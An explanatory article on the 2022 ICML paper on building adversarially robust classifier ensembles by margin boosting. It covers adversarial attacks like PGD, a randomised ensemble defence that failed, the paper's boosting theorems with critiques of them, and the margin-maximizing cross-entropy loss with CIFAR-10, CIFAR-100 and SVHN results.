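# The 2022 margin-boosting paper on robust ensembles, by Dinghuai Zhang, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues

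## What is the paper about, and why combine classifiers against adversarial inputs?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, frog or truck. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, by Dinghuai Zhang, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, is about combining several classifiers into one that resists such changes. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. Dinghuai Zhang, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio worked at Mila and the Université de Montréal, Hongyang Zhang at the University of Waterloo, Pradeep Ravikumar at Carnegie Mellon University and Arun Sai Suggala at Google Research.

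The paper treats the task as a game between a learner and an attacker. It proves that no other scheme of the same general kind can guarantee a perfect result on the training data with weaker requirements for the individual classifiers. It then derives a practical algorithm, MRBOOST.NN, from the game. In the paper's experiments, MRBOOST.NN beats both an earlier robust ensemble method and single large networks. The paper also introduces a by-product of this work, a new training loss called the margin-maximizing cross-entropy (MCE) loss, and uses it to train single networks as well.

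Hongyang Zhang had earlier worked with Xing and colleagues on *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, a training method that penalises a network when its output on an altered picture differs from its output on the original. An entry built on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. Hongyang Zhang also co-wrote a related theoretical paper with Blum, Montasser and colleagues, *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (NeurIPS 2022). It shows that a learner that is robust on only a small fraction of inputs can be used to build one that is robust on nearly all of them, provided the weak learner withstands perturbations from a larger set (usually twice the radius). For learners robust on half of the inputs or fewer, robustness at the original radius is not enough in general.

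### Attacks, and how to measure resistance to them

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers, chosen to make the classifier err. A change usually counts as small if no single number moves by more than a limit ε. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 8/255, so a colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. But the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, in whatever pattern does the most harm.

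An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute, for each colour value, which direction of change raises the network's loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this repeatedly:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x^k), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the network, $y$ the true class and $\ell$ the loss. Each step shifts every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any value past the cap back to it. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. On CIFAR-10 the step size is 2/255, so four steps in one direction are enough to reach the cap, and the other 16 can correct earlier shifts.

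Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation is never higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the picture alone, but it can be far lower. The TRADES paper gives an extreme example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips every ε along the line. The perfect rule makes no mistakes on clean inputs but gets every input wrong under attack. A rule that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time in both conditions, so it is more robust than the perfect rule.

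Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. PGD-20 may fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to tighten that bound. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two self-tuning versions of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no access to the network's internals. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Using different kinds of attack matters because some classifiers resist one kind almost completely but fail against another. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes.

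The standard defence is adversarial training (AT), which attacks the current network at each training step and trains it on the altered pictures that result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) used PGD for the attack and found that network size matters a great deal, as small networks trained against PGD failed to learn anything meaningful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the network has to learn the task and the defence together, which takes a much more complicated boundary between the classes.

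Zhang and colleagues start from the argument that a single network is often not powerful enough to answer every move the attacker can make, so they propose combining several. This argument alone doesn't fully justify an ensemble, because it shows only that more capacity should help, and a bigger network could also provide that. Their later comparison with large single networks is therefore very important.

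### Ensembles, boosting and the margin

An ensemble combines the outputs of several base classifiers, for instance by vote. Boosting builds an ensemble one classifier at a time, training each new one with more weight on the examples that the ensemble so far handles badly. In the robust version, the examples include perturbed copies of the pictures.

How safe a vote is depends on how close it was. The margin puts a number on this:

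$$\text{margin} = (\text{score of the true class}) - (\text{highest score of any other class})$$

Suppose five classifiers vote on a picture of a cat, with three possible classes. If three vote cat, one dog and one frog, the scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the margin is 0.4. If an attacker changes one cat vote to dog, cat and dog tie at 0.4 each and the margin is 0. If the attacker changes a second cat vote to dog, the ensemble predicts dog and the margin is −0.4. If all five had originally voted cat, the margin would have been 1, and the attacker would have needed to change three votes to the same wrong class to make the ensemble predict it.

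Ordinary margin boosting looks for voting weights that make the smallest margin over the training examples as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to the minimum robust margin, the smallest margin over all training examples and all allowed perturbations of them. If that number is above zero, no allowed perturbation of any training picture changes the ensemble's answer to a wrong one. (Test pictures are another matter. The hope there rests on the general finding that classifiers with large margins do better on new data.)

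### A randomised defence that failed

By 2022, ensembles had a poor reputation as a defence against adversarial inputs. Researchers had usually tried to make the members differ, so that a perturbation made for one would not fool the others. Some made the members' gradients point in different directions, and others made the members disagree about which wrong answers were most plausible. Several of these defences looked strong when published but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences of various kinds, including ensembles, though most had already been tested against a tailored attack in their original evaluations.

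Zhang and colleagues added another case to the list. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed keeping two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. They proved that if the attacker is penalized for altering pictures, then for any fixed classifier there is a random mixture of two that does better in the worst case. The intuition is that a perturbation made for one network is wasted whenever the other is chosen.

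Their method trains the first network adversarially, generates perturbed images against it, and then trains the second network on those images with ordinary training. The second network therefore learns to handle the first one's weaknesses but isn't trained against its own. At test time, the method picks the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. They reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

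The trouble lay in the attack behind the 55%. The defence picks one network and returns that network's answer. If $w$ is the probability of picking the first network, the attacker's true aim is to raise

$$w \cdot [\text{network 1 is wrong}] + (1-w) \cdot [\text{network 2 is wrong}]$$

PGD cannot maximize this directly, because "wrong" is a yes-or-no quantity with no slope. Pinot and colleagues instead averaged the two networks' logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, and attacked the average as if it came from one network. But logits have no common scale, so a network with large logits can dominate the average.

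An attack on averaged logits can miss the more damaging perturbation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two classes, and call a network's logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class its lead. Perturbation A lowers network 1's lead to −1 and leaves network 2's at 20. Perturbation B leaves network 1's lead at 1 and halves network 2's to 10. If the defence uses network 1 with probability 0.8 and network 2 with probability 0.2, the weighted average lead is 3.2 under A and 2.8 under B. The attack therefore selects B, which fools neither network, even though A would fool network 1 and make the defence fail four times out of five.

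Zhang and colleagues converted each network's logits to probabilities first and averaged those. Their attack looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$-\log\left(w\, p_1(y) + (1-w)\, p_2(y)\right)$$

where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities the two networks give to the true class. No probability exceeds 1, so neither network can swamp the other. In the invented example the averaged probability of the true class is about 0.42 under A and 0.78 under B, and the attack picks A. They rebuilt the defence on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network and got these results:

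| Defence and test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pair, clean pictures | 79.08 |
| Random pair, perturbations made for network 1 only | 54.60 |
| Random pair, attack on averaged logits | 60.72 |
| Random pair, attack on averaged probabilities | 37.37 |
| One adversarially trained network, clean pictures | 80.29 |
| One adversarially trained network, PGD-20 | 45.08 |

Changing what the attack averages lowers the pair's robust accuracy by more than 23 points, to below that of a single adversarially trained network of the same design. The second and third rows also show that an attack that leaves out network 2 lowers accuracy more than the attack supposedly aimed at both. That alone is reason for suspicion, and it takes almost no effort to check.

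Pinot and colleagues checked their PGD attack carefully. They restarted it three times, doubled its steps from 100 to 200 with no change in the result, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. They also note in their supplement that the two networks' logits can differ widely on the same picture, and that averaging losses sometimes works better. They acted on this in a second attack, but still ran PGD on averaged logits. Their checks tested only whether PGD had optimized its objective, which it had, and so did not reveal that the objective itself was wrong.

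Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, independently broke the same defence much more broadly, which is stronger evidence than one re-run with one network design. They found that a version of PGD that averages the two networks' losses also gives misleading results, and they proved why for linear classifiers. The attack follows a compromise between the directions that would fool each classifier, and it can stop short of both decision boundaries even when a perturbation aimed at either one would have crossed it.

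Their replacement, called ARC, attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most often. For each network, it estimates the shortest step across the nearest class boundary and keeps that step only if the defence's expected accuracy does not rise. With ResNet-20, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10, the random pair's robust accuracy fell from 61.10% under the averaged-loss attack to 40.71% under ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 45.66% under PGD. The pair also scored below the single network on all five network designs they tried, and on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they varied the odds of picking each network and measured accuracy with ARC, the best setting was always to use only the adversarially trained one.

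They also gave the averaged-loss attack ten random restarts, keeping the perturbation with the highest average loss each time. Measured robust accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The extra computation made the attack weaker because it got better at maximising average loss rather than the defence's error rate.

This undermines Pinot and colleagues' method for building a mixture, but not their theorem, which concerns ideal mixtures. To evaluate an ensemble properly, an attack has to go through the same combining step that the defence uses to make predictions. The ensembles that MRBOOST.NN produces are easier to test in this respect because they involve no random draw. They average their members' logits and predict from the average, so PGD on averaged logits attacks the same output that they use to predict.

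## When can weak classifiers be combined into a robust one, and does the algorithm find the combination?

Zhang and colleagues start from a family of base classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks of a given size, and give each member a share of the vote. Let $Q$ stand for the shares and $[h_Q(x)]_j$ for the total share that votes for class $j$ on picture $x$. The aim is to choose the $Q$ with the largest minimum robust margin:

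$$\max_{Q}\ \min_{(x,y),\ y'\neq y,\ \delta}\ [h_Q(x+\delta)]_y-[h_Q(x+\delta)]_{y'}$$

This is a zero-sum game. The learner picks $Q$, then the attacker picks a training picture $x$ with true class $y$, a wrong class $y'$ and an allowed perturbation $\delta$ to make the true class's lead as small as possible. The value of the game is the lead that remains when both play optimally. If it is above zero, some vote is perfectly robust on the training set.

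Breiman's *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) had already described boosting as a game in which one player picks training examples and the other picks a weighted combination of predictors. The robust version also lets the first player alter the examples.

### What the base classifiers must be able to do

Suppose the attacker has to move first, by fixing a probability distribution $P$ over combinations $(x, y, y', \delta)$. The weak learning condition in Theorem 1 requires that for every such $P$, the family contains a classifier $h$ with

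$$P[h(x+\delta)=y]\ \ge\ P[h(x+\delta)=y']+\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant, the same for all $P$. Random guessing hits $y$ and $y'$ equally often, so it scores a difference of zero. With two classes, the condition amounts to an accuracy of at least $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 55% if $\tau = 0.1$.

The condition must hold for every distribution, including those that put all the weight on the inputs that are hardest for the family. Suppose two training pictures from different classes are so alike that one altered picture could have come from either. The attacker can put half the weight on each original picture and name the other picture's class as the wrong answer. Every classifier then scores zero, so no family meets the condition. The minimum robust margin cannot be above zero either, and a vote split evenly among classifiers that each give one fixed answer for every picture would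 count as optimal.

By Theorem 1, the condition holds exactly when the best vote is perfectly robust on the training set. The proof treats the problem as a game in which the learner gets +1 when a classifier outputs $y$, −1 when it outputs $y'$ and 0 when it outputs any other class. The condition means that whatever $P$ the attacker fixes, the learner can choose a classifier whose average payoff is at least $\tau$. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter if both players may mix their choices, so the learner can also fix one mixture $Q$ in advance and get at least $\tau$ on average against every attack. The average payoff of a mixture on one combination is the share of votes for $y$ minus the share for $y'$, which is the margin. The same reasoning in reverse proves the converse, and the largest $\tau$ for which the condition holds equals the best minimum robust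 margin.

With infinitely many perturbations, the minimax theorem requires extra conditions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the sets of classifiers and perturbations are compact. Strictly, the theorem also requires a continuity condition, because each outcome is either right or wrong. Counting ties as errors satisfies this condition if the networks' scores vary continuously with the picture.

The framework is optimal in the sense that no other boosting framework can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set under a milder condition (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. If another method guarantees a perfect vote under condition C, then C implies that a perfect vote exists, which in turn implies the weak learning condition, so C cannot be milder than that condition. Mukherjee and Schapire obtained a similar result for unperturbed data in 2013.

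"Optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than it may seem, because any method that finds a perfect vote whenever one exists is optimal in the same sense, whether or not it maximises the margin. Theorem 2 also applies only to votes over members of the family, and only to training data. Other ways of combining classifiers can matter. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, notes that the best known error rate for boosting with two classes comes from a classifier that is not a vote over the base family. Theorem 2 also does not limit the number of classifiers needed. For ordinary data, *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) gave an algorithm, SparsiBoost, with the best possible trade-off between the minimum margin and the number of classifiers.

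### A vote of fragile classifiers

The main rival is the method of Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, which Zhang and colleagues call RobBoost. Its weak learning condition looks similar, but the attacker moves later. For every weighting of training pictures and wrong classes, some classifier must satisfy

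$$P[\text{right under all } \delta]\ \ge\ P[\text{some } \delta \text{ makes it output } y']+\tau$$

Here the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the classifier. Under the condition in Theorem 1, the attacker has to choose a distribution of perturbations before seeing the classifier, which makes correct classification much easier.

Proposition 3 shows that the gap exists. The training set has one example, at the point 0 on a line, with true class 1. The attacker may move it anywhere in $[-1, 1]$. Each classifier in the family outputs the wrong class on one interval of width 0.1 and the right class everywhere else. An attacker who knows the classifier can move the example into the interval where that classifier is wrong, so no classifier in the family is robust and RobBoost's condition fails.

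If three classifiers have bad intervals $[-0.5,-0.4]$, $[0,0.1]$ and $[0.5,0.6]$, no perturbation fools more than one of them. The vote is then right for every perturbation, by at least two to one, and the minimum robust margin is $2/3-1/3=1/3$.

More classifiers do better still. Nineteen separate intervals of width 0.1 fit into $[-1,1]$, and an equal vote of the matching classifiers has a margin of at least $18/19-1/19=17/19$, or about 0.89. The attacker can hold the learner to exactly that by choosing at random among the nineteen points −0.9, −0.8, …, 0.9, because every bad interval contains at least one of them. The two players' best strategies meet at the same value, as the minimax theorem requires. (The proof in the paper settles for $\tau=0.2$, which is enough for its purpose but well below what the example allows.)

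From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that RobBoost's framework is "strictly" sub-optimal. That is true of its guarantees, but it doesn't mean the algorithm must fail here, because Abernethy and colleagues proved only that their condition is sufficient for a perfect vote, not that it is necessary. In practice, RobBoost trains networks by gradient descent without checking the condition, so experiments are needed to compare the two methods on real images.

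### How MRBOOST looks for the vote

Knowing that a good vote exists doesn't produce one. MRBOOST, the paper's theoretical algorithm, looks for it by playing the game over and over. It keeps a weight on every combination of training picture, wrong class and perturbation, all equal at the start. Each round has two steps:

1. Choose the classifier $h_t$ with the lowest weighted loss, where the loss is −1 for outputting $y$, +1 for outputting $y'$ and 0 for any other class.
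2. Set each combination's new weight proportional to $\exp(\eta \times \text{its total loss so far})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

After $T$ rounds the output is an equal vote of $h_1,\dots,h_T$. The exponential rule raises the weight of perturbations that fool many of the classifiers chosen so far, but it doesn't put all the weight on the worst one. If it did, the next classifier could classify that perturbation correctly and still fail on the others.

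On the line, the first choice is arbitrary, since every classifier errs on 5% of the weight. Suppose the first classifier's bad interval is $[0,0.1]$. The weight per unit length there rises by a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ relative to everywhere else, so the next classifier's bad interval will avoid it, except perhaps at an endpoint. But if the first three intervals are $[0,0.1]$, $[0.1,0.2]$ and $[0.2,0.3]$, two of the three classifiers err at the point 0.1, so the vote is wrong there.

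Zhang and colleagues note that with no perturbations allowed, MRBOOST becomes AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, except for the choice of $\eta$. MRBOOST gives all classifiers equal votes, while AdaBoost gives each a vote of $\frac12\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, where $e$ is its weighted error, so a classifier with 10% error gets more than five times the vote of one with 40% error.

For AdaBoost with two classes, Høgsgaard verifies that if every classifier's weighted error is at most $1/2-\gamma$, then $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ rounds are enough to push all $n$ training margins above $\gamma/2$. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma=0.1$, that is about 1,080 rounds, which is practical. But an attacker who can choose from a continuum of perturbations in effect makes $n$ infinite, so the bound no longer gives a finite number of rounds.

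### The convergence theorem

Theorem 4 is meant to deal with that. It states that after $T$ rounds with $\eta\le 1/(2\sqrt T)$, MRBOOST's minimum robust margin is within

$$\xi(T)=\frac{3\,\left|\ln\left(nK\cdot\mathrm{Vol}\right)\right|}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best possible, where $K$ is the number of classes and Vol is the volume of the set of allowed perturbations. The argument is a standard one. Each $h_t$ is a best reply to the attacker's current weights, so the attacker's average gain cannot exceed the value of the game. If exponential weights also guarantee the attacker nearly as much as the best single attack would have earned in hindsight, then no single attack can do much better than that value against the finished vote.

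CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $K=10$ classes, and the allowed perturbations form a box with sides of length $2\epsilon=16/255$ in 3,072 dimensions. The logarithm of the box's volume is $3072\times\ln(16/255)\approx-8{,}505$, and $\ln(nK)$ adds about 13, so $\xi(T)\approx 25{,}500/\sqrt T$. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so two margins differ by at most 2, and the bound is trivial until $T$ exceeds roughly 160 million rounds. The experiments use five rounds, for which the bound is about 11,400.

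The bound is loose, and it also depends on the units in which pixels are measured. If we choose the unit so that $\epsilon=0.5$, the box has volume 1 and the bound drops to about $39/\sqrt T$. At a value of $\epsilon$ near 0.498, $nK\cdot\mathrm{Vol}$ equals 1, so its logarithm is 0 and $\xi(T)=0$ even for $T=1$. The first classifier would then have to be as robust as the best vote. Changing the unit doesn't change the pictures, the networks or the algorithm, so the theorem can't be right as stated. The version in the paper's proof adds 1 to the logarithm, which prevents this zero but not the dependence on units.

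The example on the line is a counterexample to both versions of the bound if every bad interval is shrunk to a single point. A single point has zero weight under a continuous distribution, so every classifier has zero weighted error. Raising the weight at one point does not change the distribution, so MRBOOST may pick the same classifier in every round. The final vote is then that one classifier, with a minimum robust margin of −1, while an equal vote of 100 different classifiers has a margin of 0.98. The stated bound, $3\ln 4/\sqrt T\approx4.16/\sqrt T$, is below the actual gap of 1.98 from the fifth round on, and the version with the +1 falls below it from the fourteenth.

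This failure can happen even without ties. Suppose we add a classifier that errs only at the point 0.5 to the earlier example with intervals of width 0.1. It is then the only one with zero weighted error, so MRBOOST has to pick it every time, even though the other classifiers could form a vote with a margin of 17/19.

The theorem lacks a condition on the volume of the error region. Its proof assumes only that losses are bounded and measurable, so one perturbation can cause a large loss while everything around it is harmless. *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses* (2018) gives a guarantee for exponential weights over a continuum, but assumes that the functions are Lipschitz, meaning that they change no faster than a fixed rate, so points close enough to a bad point are also bad. A related approach compares exponential weights with the best fraction of choices instead of the single best,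 which *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) notes is partly possible.

Suppose that wherever a vote does badly, it does about as badly on at least a fraction $v$ of the attacker's starting weight. With a suitable step size, the usual analysis of exponential weights then gives an error of about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/v)/T}$. Since $v$ is a fraction, it has no units, so this bound also avoids the problem with units.

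A rough estimate for CIFAR-10 comes from letting the attacker change each colour value only in whole steps, from −8 to +8. Each of a picture's 3,072 values then has 17 options, and there are 50,000 pictures with 9 wrong classes each, so $1/v=450{,}000\times17^{3072}$. The error bound becomes about $132/\sqrt T$, which is informative only after about 4,400 rounds. That is far fewer than 160 million, but still far more than five. The bound also assumes that each round finds the best classifier in the whole family, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

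### Does a larger minimum margin help on new pictures?

The results so far concern only training images. The reason to maximise the minimum margin, rather than just get it above zero, is the belief that large margins on training data lead to fewer errors on new data. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues proved, for ordinary votes, that the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin below some level $\theta$, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the base classifiers and shrinks as $\theta$ or the number of examples grows.

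Breiman proved a sharper bound and then found evidence against the margin explanation. His algorithm arc-gv follows AdaBoost but subtracts $\frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ from each new classifier's vote, where $\rho$ is the minimum margin reached so far. If the base classifiers are good enough, its minimum margin converges to the largest possible value. With 16-leaf decision trees as base classifiers, arc-gv had consistently higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case.

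Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting and got the same pattern:

| Data set | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Average tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
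| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

They explain this by the tree depths in the last column. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper, and deeper trees overfit more easily. So arc-gv had achieved its margins with more complex base classifiers, and the 1998 bound grows with their complexity. This explanation is convincing for breast cancer and ionosphere, but less so for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths are nearly equal and arc-gv's error is still almost double.

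Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, trees with a single test, which cannot grow more complex. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but its average margin was far lower on all five (0.07 against 0.27 for breast cancer, for example). AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five, mostly by small amounts. Reyzin and Schapire took this as support for the margin theory, since the 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins. But the results do not support maximising the minimum margin, which is what MRBOOST does.

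Later theory points the same way. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) derived a bound from a different quantity, the "Emargin", that is always sharper than Breiman's, and concluded that the minimum margin may not be crucial. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, settled the best possible bound for finite families, up to constant factors. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the chance of an unlucky sample, it has the form

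$$L+\sqrt{L\,c/\theta^2}+c/\theta^2$$

where $L$ is the share of training examples with margin at most $\theta$ and $c$ is the complexity of the family divided by the number of examples. Take $c=0.001$. An ensemble whose margins are all just above 0.05 gets a bound of 0.4. One that leaves 1% of examples at or below 0.3, possibly even misclassified, gets about 0.03. Giving up on a few hard examples can be well worth it, and an algorithm that looks only at the minimum will never do it.

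The minimum margin does still give a valid guarantee. Høgsgaard used it to prove a bound for AdaBoost that matches the known worst case up to a constant. Write $r=n\gamma^2/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the base family can label in every possible way. Apart from a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\max(1,\ \ln r)}{r}$$

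Large neural networks can memorise random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so $d$ is at least $n$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1/2, $r$ is below 1/4 and the fraction is above 4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the fraction gives no useful bound on it. Abernethy and colleagues left generalization bounds out of their paper because the existing ones are far too loose, even for ordinary training of deep networks.

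These results are also about unaltered inputs and two classes, so applying them to robust margins takes a further step. Reyzin and Schapire's finding about tree depth is a warning for ensembles of networks too. Using the same architecture for every member fixes the number of weights, much as Breiman fixed the number of leaves, but it doesn't ensure that the trained networks are equally complex.

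## What is the margin-maximizing cross-entropy loss, and how much does it help a single network?

MRBOOST chooses each new classifier by a loss that only takes the values −1, 0 and +1, and gradient descent can't train a network on such a loss. A small change to the weights usually leaves the network's answer the same, so the loss stays constant and its gradient is zero. When the answer does change, the loss jumps, and it has no gradient at the jump. Other kinds of search don't help much either. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) notes that minimising the yes-or-no error under attack is NP-hard for most families of classifiers, so nobody knows a fast general method.

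The usual way out is to train on a smooth substitute. The standard one is the cross-entropy (CE) loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,y)=-g_y+\ln\sum_j e^{g_j}$$

Here $g_j$ is the logit of class $j$. MRBOOST also tracks which wrong class $y'$ is the threat, and CE has no separate term for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second cross-entropy, computed on the logits with their signs reversed:

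$$\mathrm{MCE}(g,y,y')=\mathrm{CE}(g,y)+\mathrm{CE}(-g,y')$$

Reversing the signs makes the lowest logit the highest, so the second term is small when $y'$ has the lowest logit. With two classes, both terms equal $\ln(1+e^{g_{y'}-g_y})$, so MCE is exactly twice CE. The two losses differ by more than this constant factor only when there are three or more classes.

To train a single network, Zhang and colleagues average MCE over all $K-1$ wrong classes. But only one class can have the lowest logit, so the averaged term has to settle for a compromise, and its gradient shows which one. Let

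$$q_j=\frac{e^{-g_j}}{\sum_k e^{-g_k}}$$

which is large for classes with low logits. The derivative of the averaged second term is $-q_y$ for the true logit and $\frac{1}{K-1}-q_j$ for a wrong logit $j$. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the true logit. It lowers a wrong logit if $q_j$ is below $1/(K-1)$ and raises it if $q_j$ is above. High wrong logits come down, very low ones go up, and the pull stops only when they are all equal.

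Here are two cases with three classes and a true logit of 0:

| Wrong logits | Probabilities (true class first) | CE | Second term | Averaged MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.693, −0.693 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 1.61 |
| −0.105, −2.303 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.693 | 1.290 | 1.98 |

CE depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is the same in both cases. MCE is higher in the second case, where an attacker has to close a gap of only 0.105 to change the answer.

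### Does it maximise the margin?

A lower MCE does not always mean a larger margin. With a true logit of 0, wrong logits of −1 and −10 give a margin of 1 and an averaged MCE of 4.81. Wrong logits of −0.5 and −0.5 give half the margin but a much lower MCE of 1.75. Even wrong logits of 0.1 and 0.1, which make the network misclassify the picture, give an MCE of only 2.30. The loss is high in the first case because the class with logit −10 is very unlikely, which does no harm.

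An older loss, boosted cross-entropy, avoids this. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) writes it as CE plus $-\ln(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The loss is 0.63 for the case with margin 1 and 1.11 for the case with margin 0.5, so the larger margin correctly gets the lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues justify MCE partly by arguing that CE does not necessarily increase the gap between the true logit and a given wrong one. This is incorrect for a step taken on the logits themselves, because CE raises the true logit and lowers every wrong one, which widens every gap. In a related proof, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows that the cross-entropy loss in adversarial training (AT) approaches its minimum only as the true class's margins go to infinity.

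CE and MCE differ mainly in the size of their gradients once the network is confident. With logits of 0 for the true class and −5 and −10 for the others, CE pushes the runner-up's logit down with a gradient of about 0.007, and MCE's second term adds about 0.49. When the wrong logits are uneven, MCE therefore keeps a substantial gradient long after CE's has nearly vanished. MCE always pushes the runner-up down relative to the true class, although a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a larger margin.

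### Putting MCE into existing training methods

In adversarial training (AT), Zhang and colleagues train the network to minimise averaged MCE instead of CE, and they generate the training perturbations with an attack that maximises averaged MCE too. They call this attack SAMPLER.ALL.

The new attack could matter by itself, as an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) helps to show. A classifier gives the input $(x_1,x_2)$ the logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.8. The attack that maximises CE moves it to $(0,-0.2)$, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. An attack aimed at the margin makes the classifier fail. So does the attack that maximises averaged MCE, which moves the input to a point where the logits are about 0.33, −0.44 and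 0.44, and the third class wins. Averaged MCE is only slightly higher there, at 2.016, than at the point that maximises CE, where it is 2.006.

TRADES needs a larger change. Its original loss is CE on the unaltered picture plus λ times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the outputs for the original and altered pictures. The MCE version is

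$$\mathrm{MCE}_{\text{avg}}(g(x),y)+\lambda\max_{x'}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))+\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p(x)\,\|\,\tilde p(x'))\right]$$

where $p$ holds the usual probabilities and $\tilde p$ the ones computed from the sign-reversed logits. With λ set to 6, the penalty for changing the output now has two parts instead of one. Some of any gain could come from that extra weight, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

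They also combined MCE with three other methods. MART uses the boosted cross-entropy and focuses on images the network handles badly, AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, and GAIR gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. MART is an especially useful comparison because its original loss already has a margin term.

MCE adds very little training time because it reuses logits the network has already computed. On an Nvidia A100 chip, one pass through the training data went from 71 to 72 seconds on CIFAR-10, from 70 to 72 on CIFAR-100 and from 99 to 101 on SVHN.

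### Results for single networks

The first tests used ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Zhang and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, against a ten-step PGD attack and tested it with PGD-20. Robust accuracy tends to peak partway through training and then fall, a problem known as robust overfitting, so they reported both the best epoch and the last. Robust accuracy in per cent was:

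| Data set | AT, best epoch | AT + MCE, best epoch | AT, last epoch | AT + MCE, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.09 | 53.25 | 42.76 | 46.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.95 | 51.86 | 46.39 | 48.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.09 | 28.25 | 22.96 | 24.93 |

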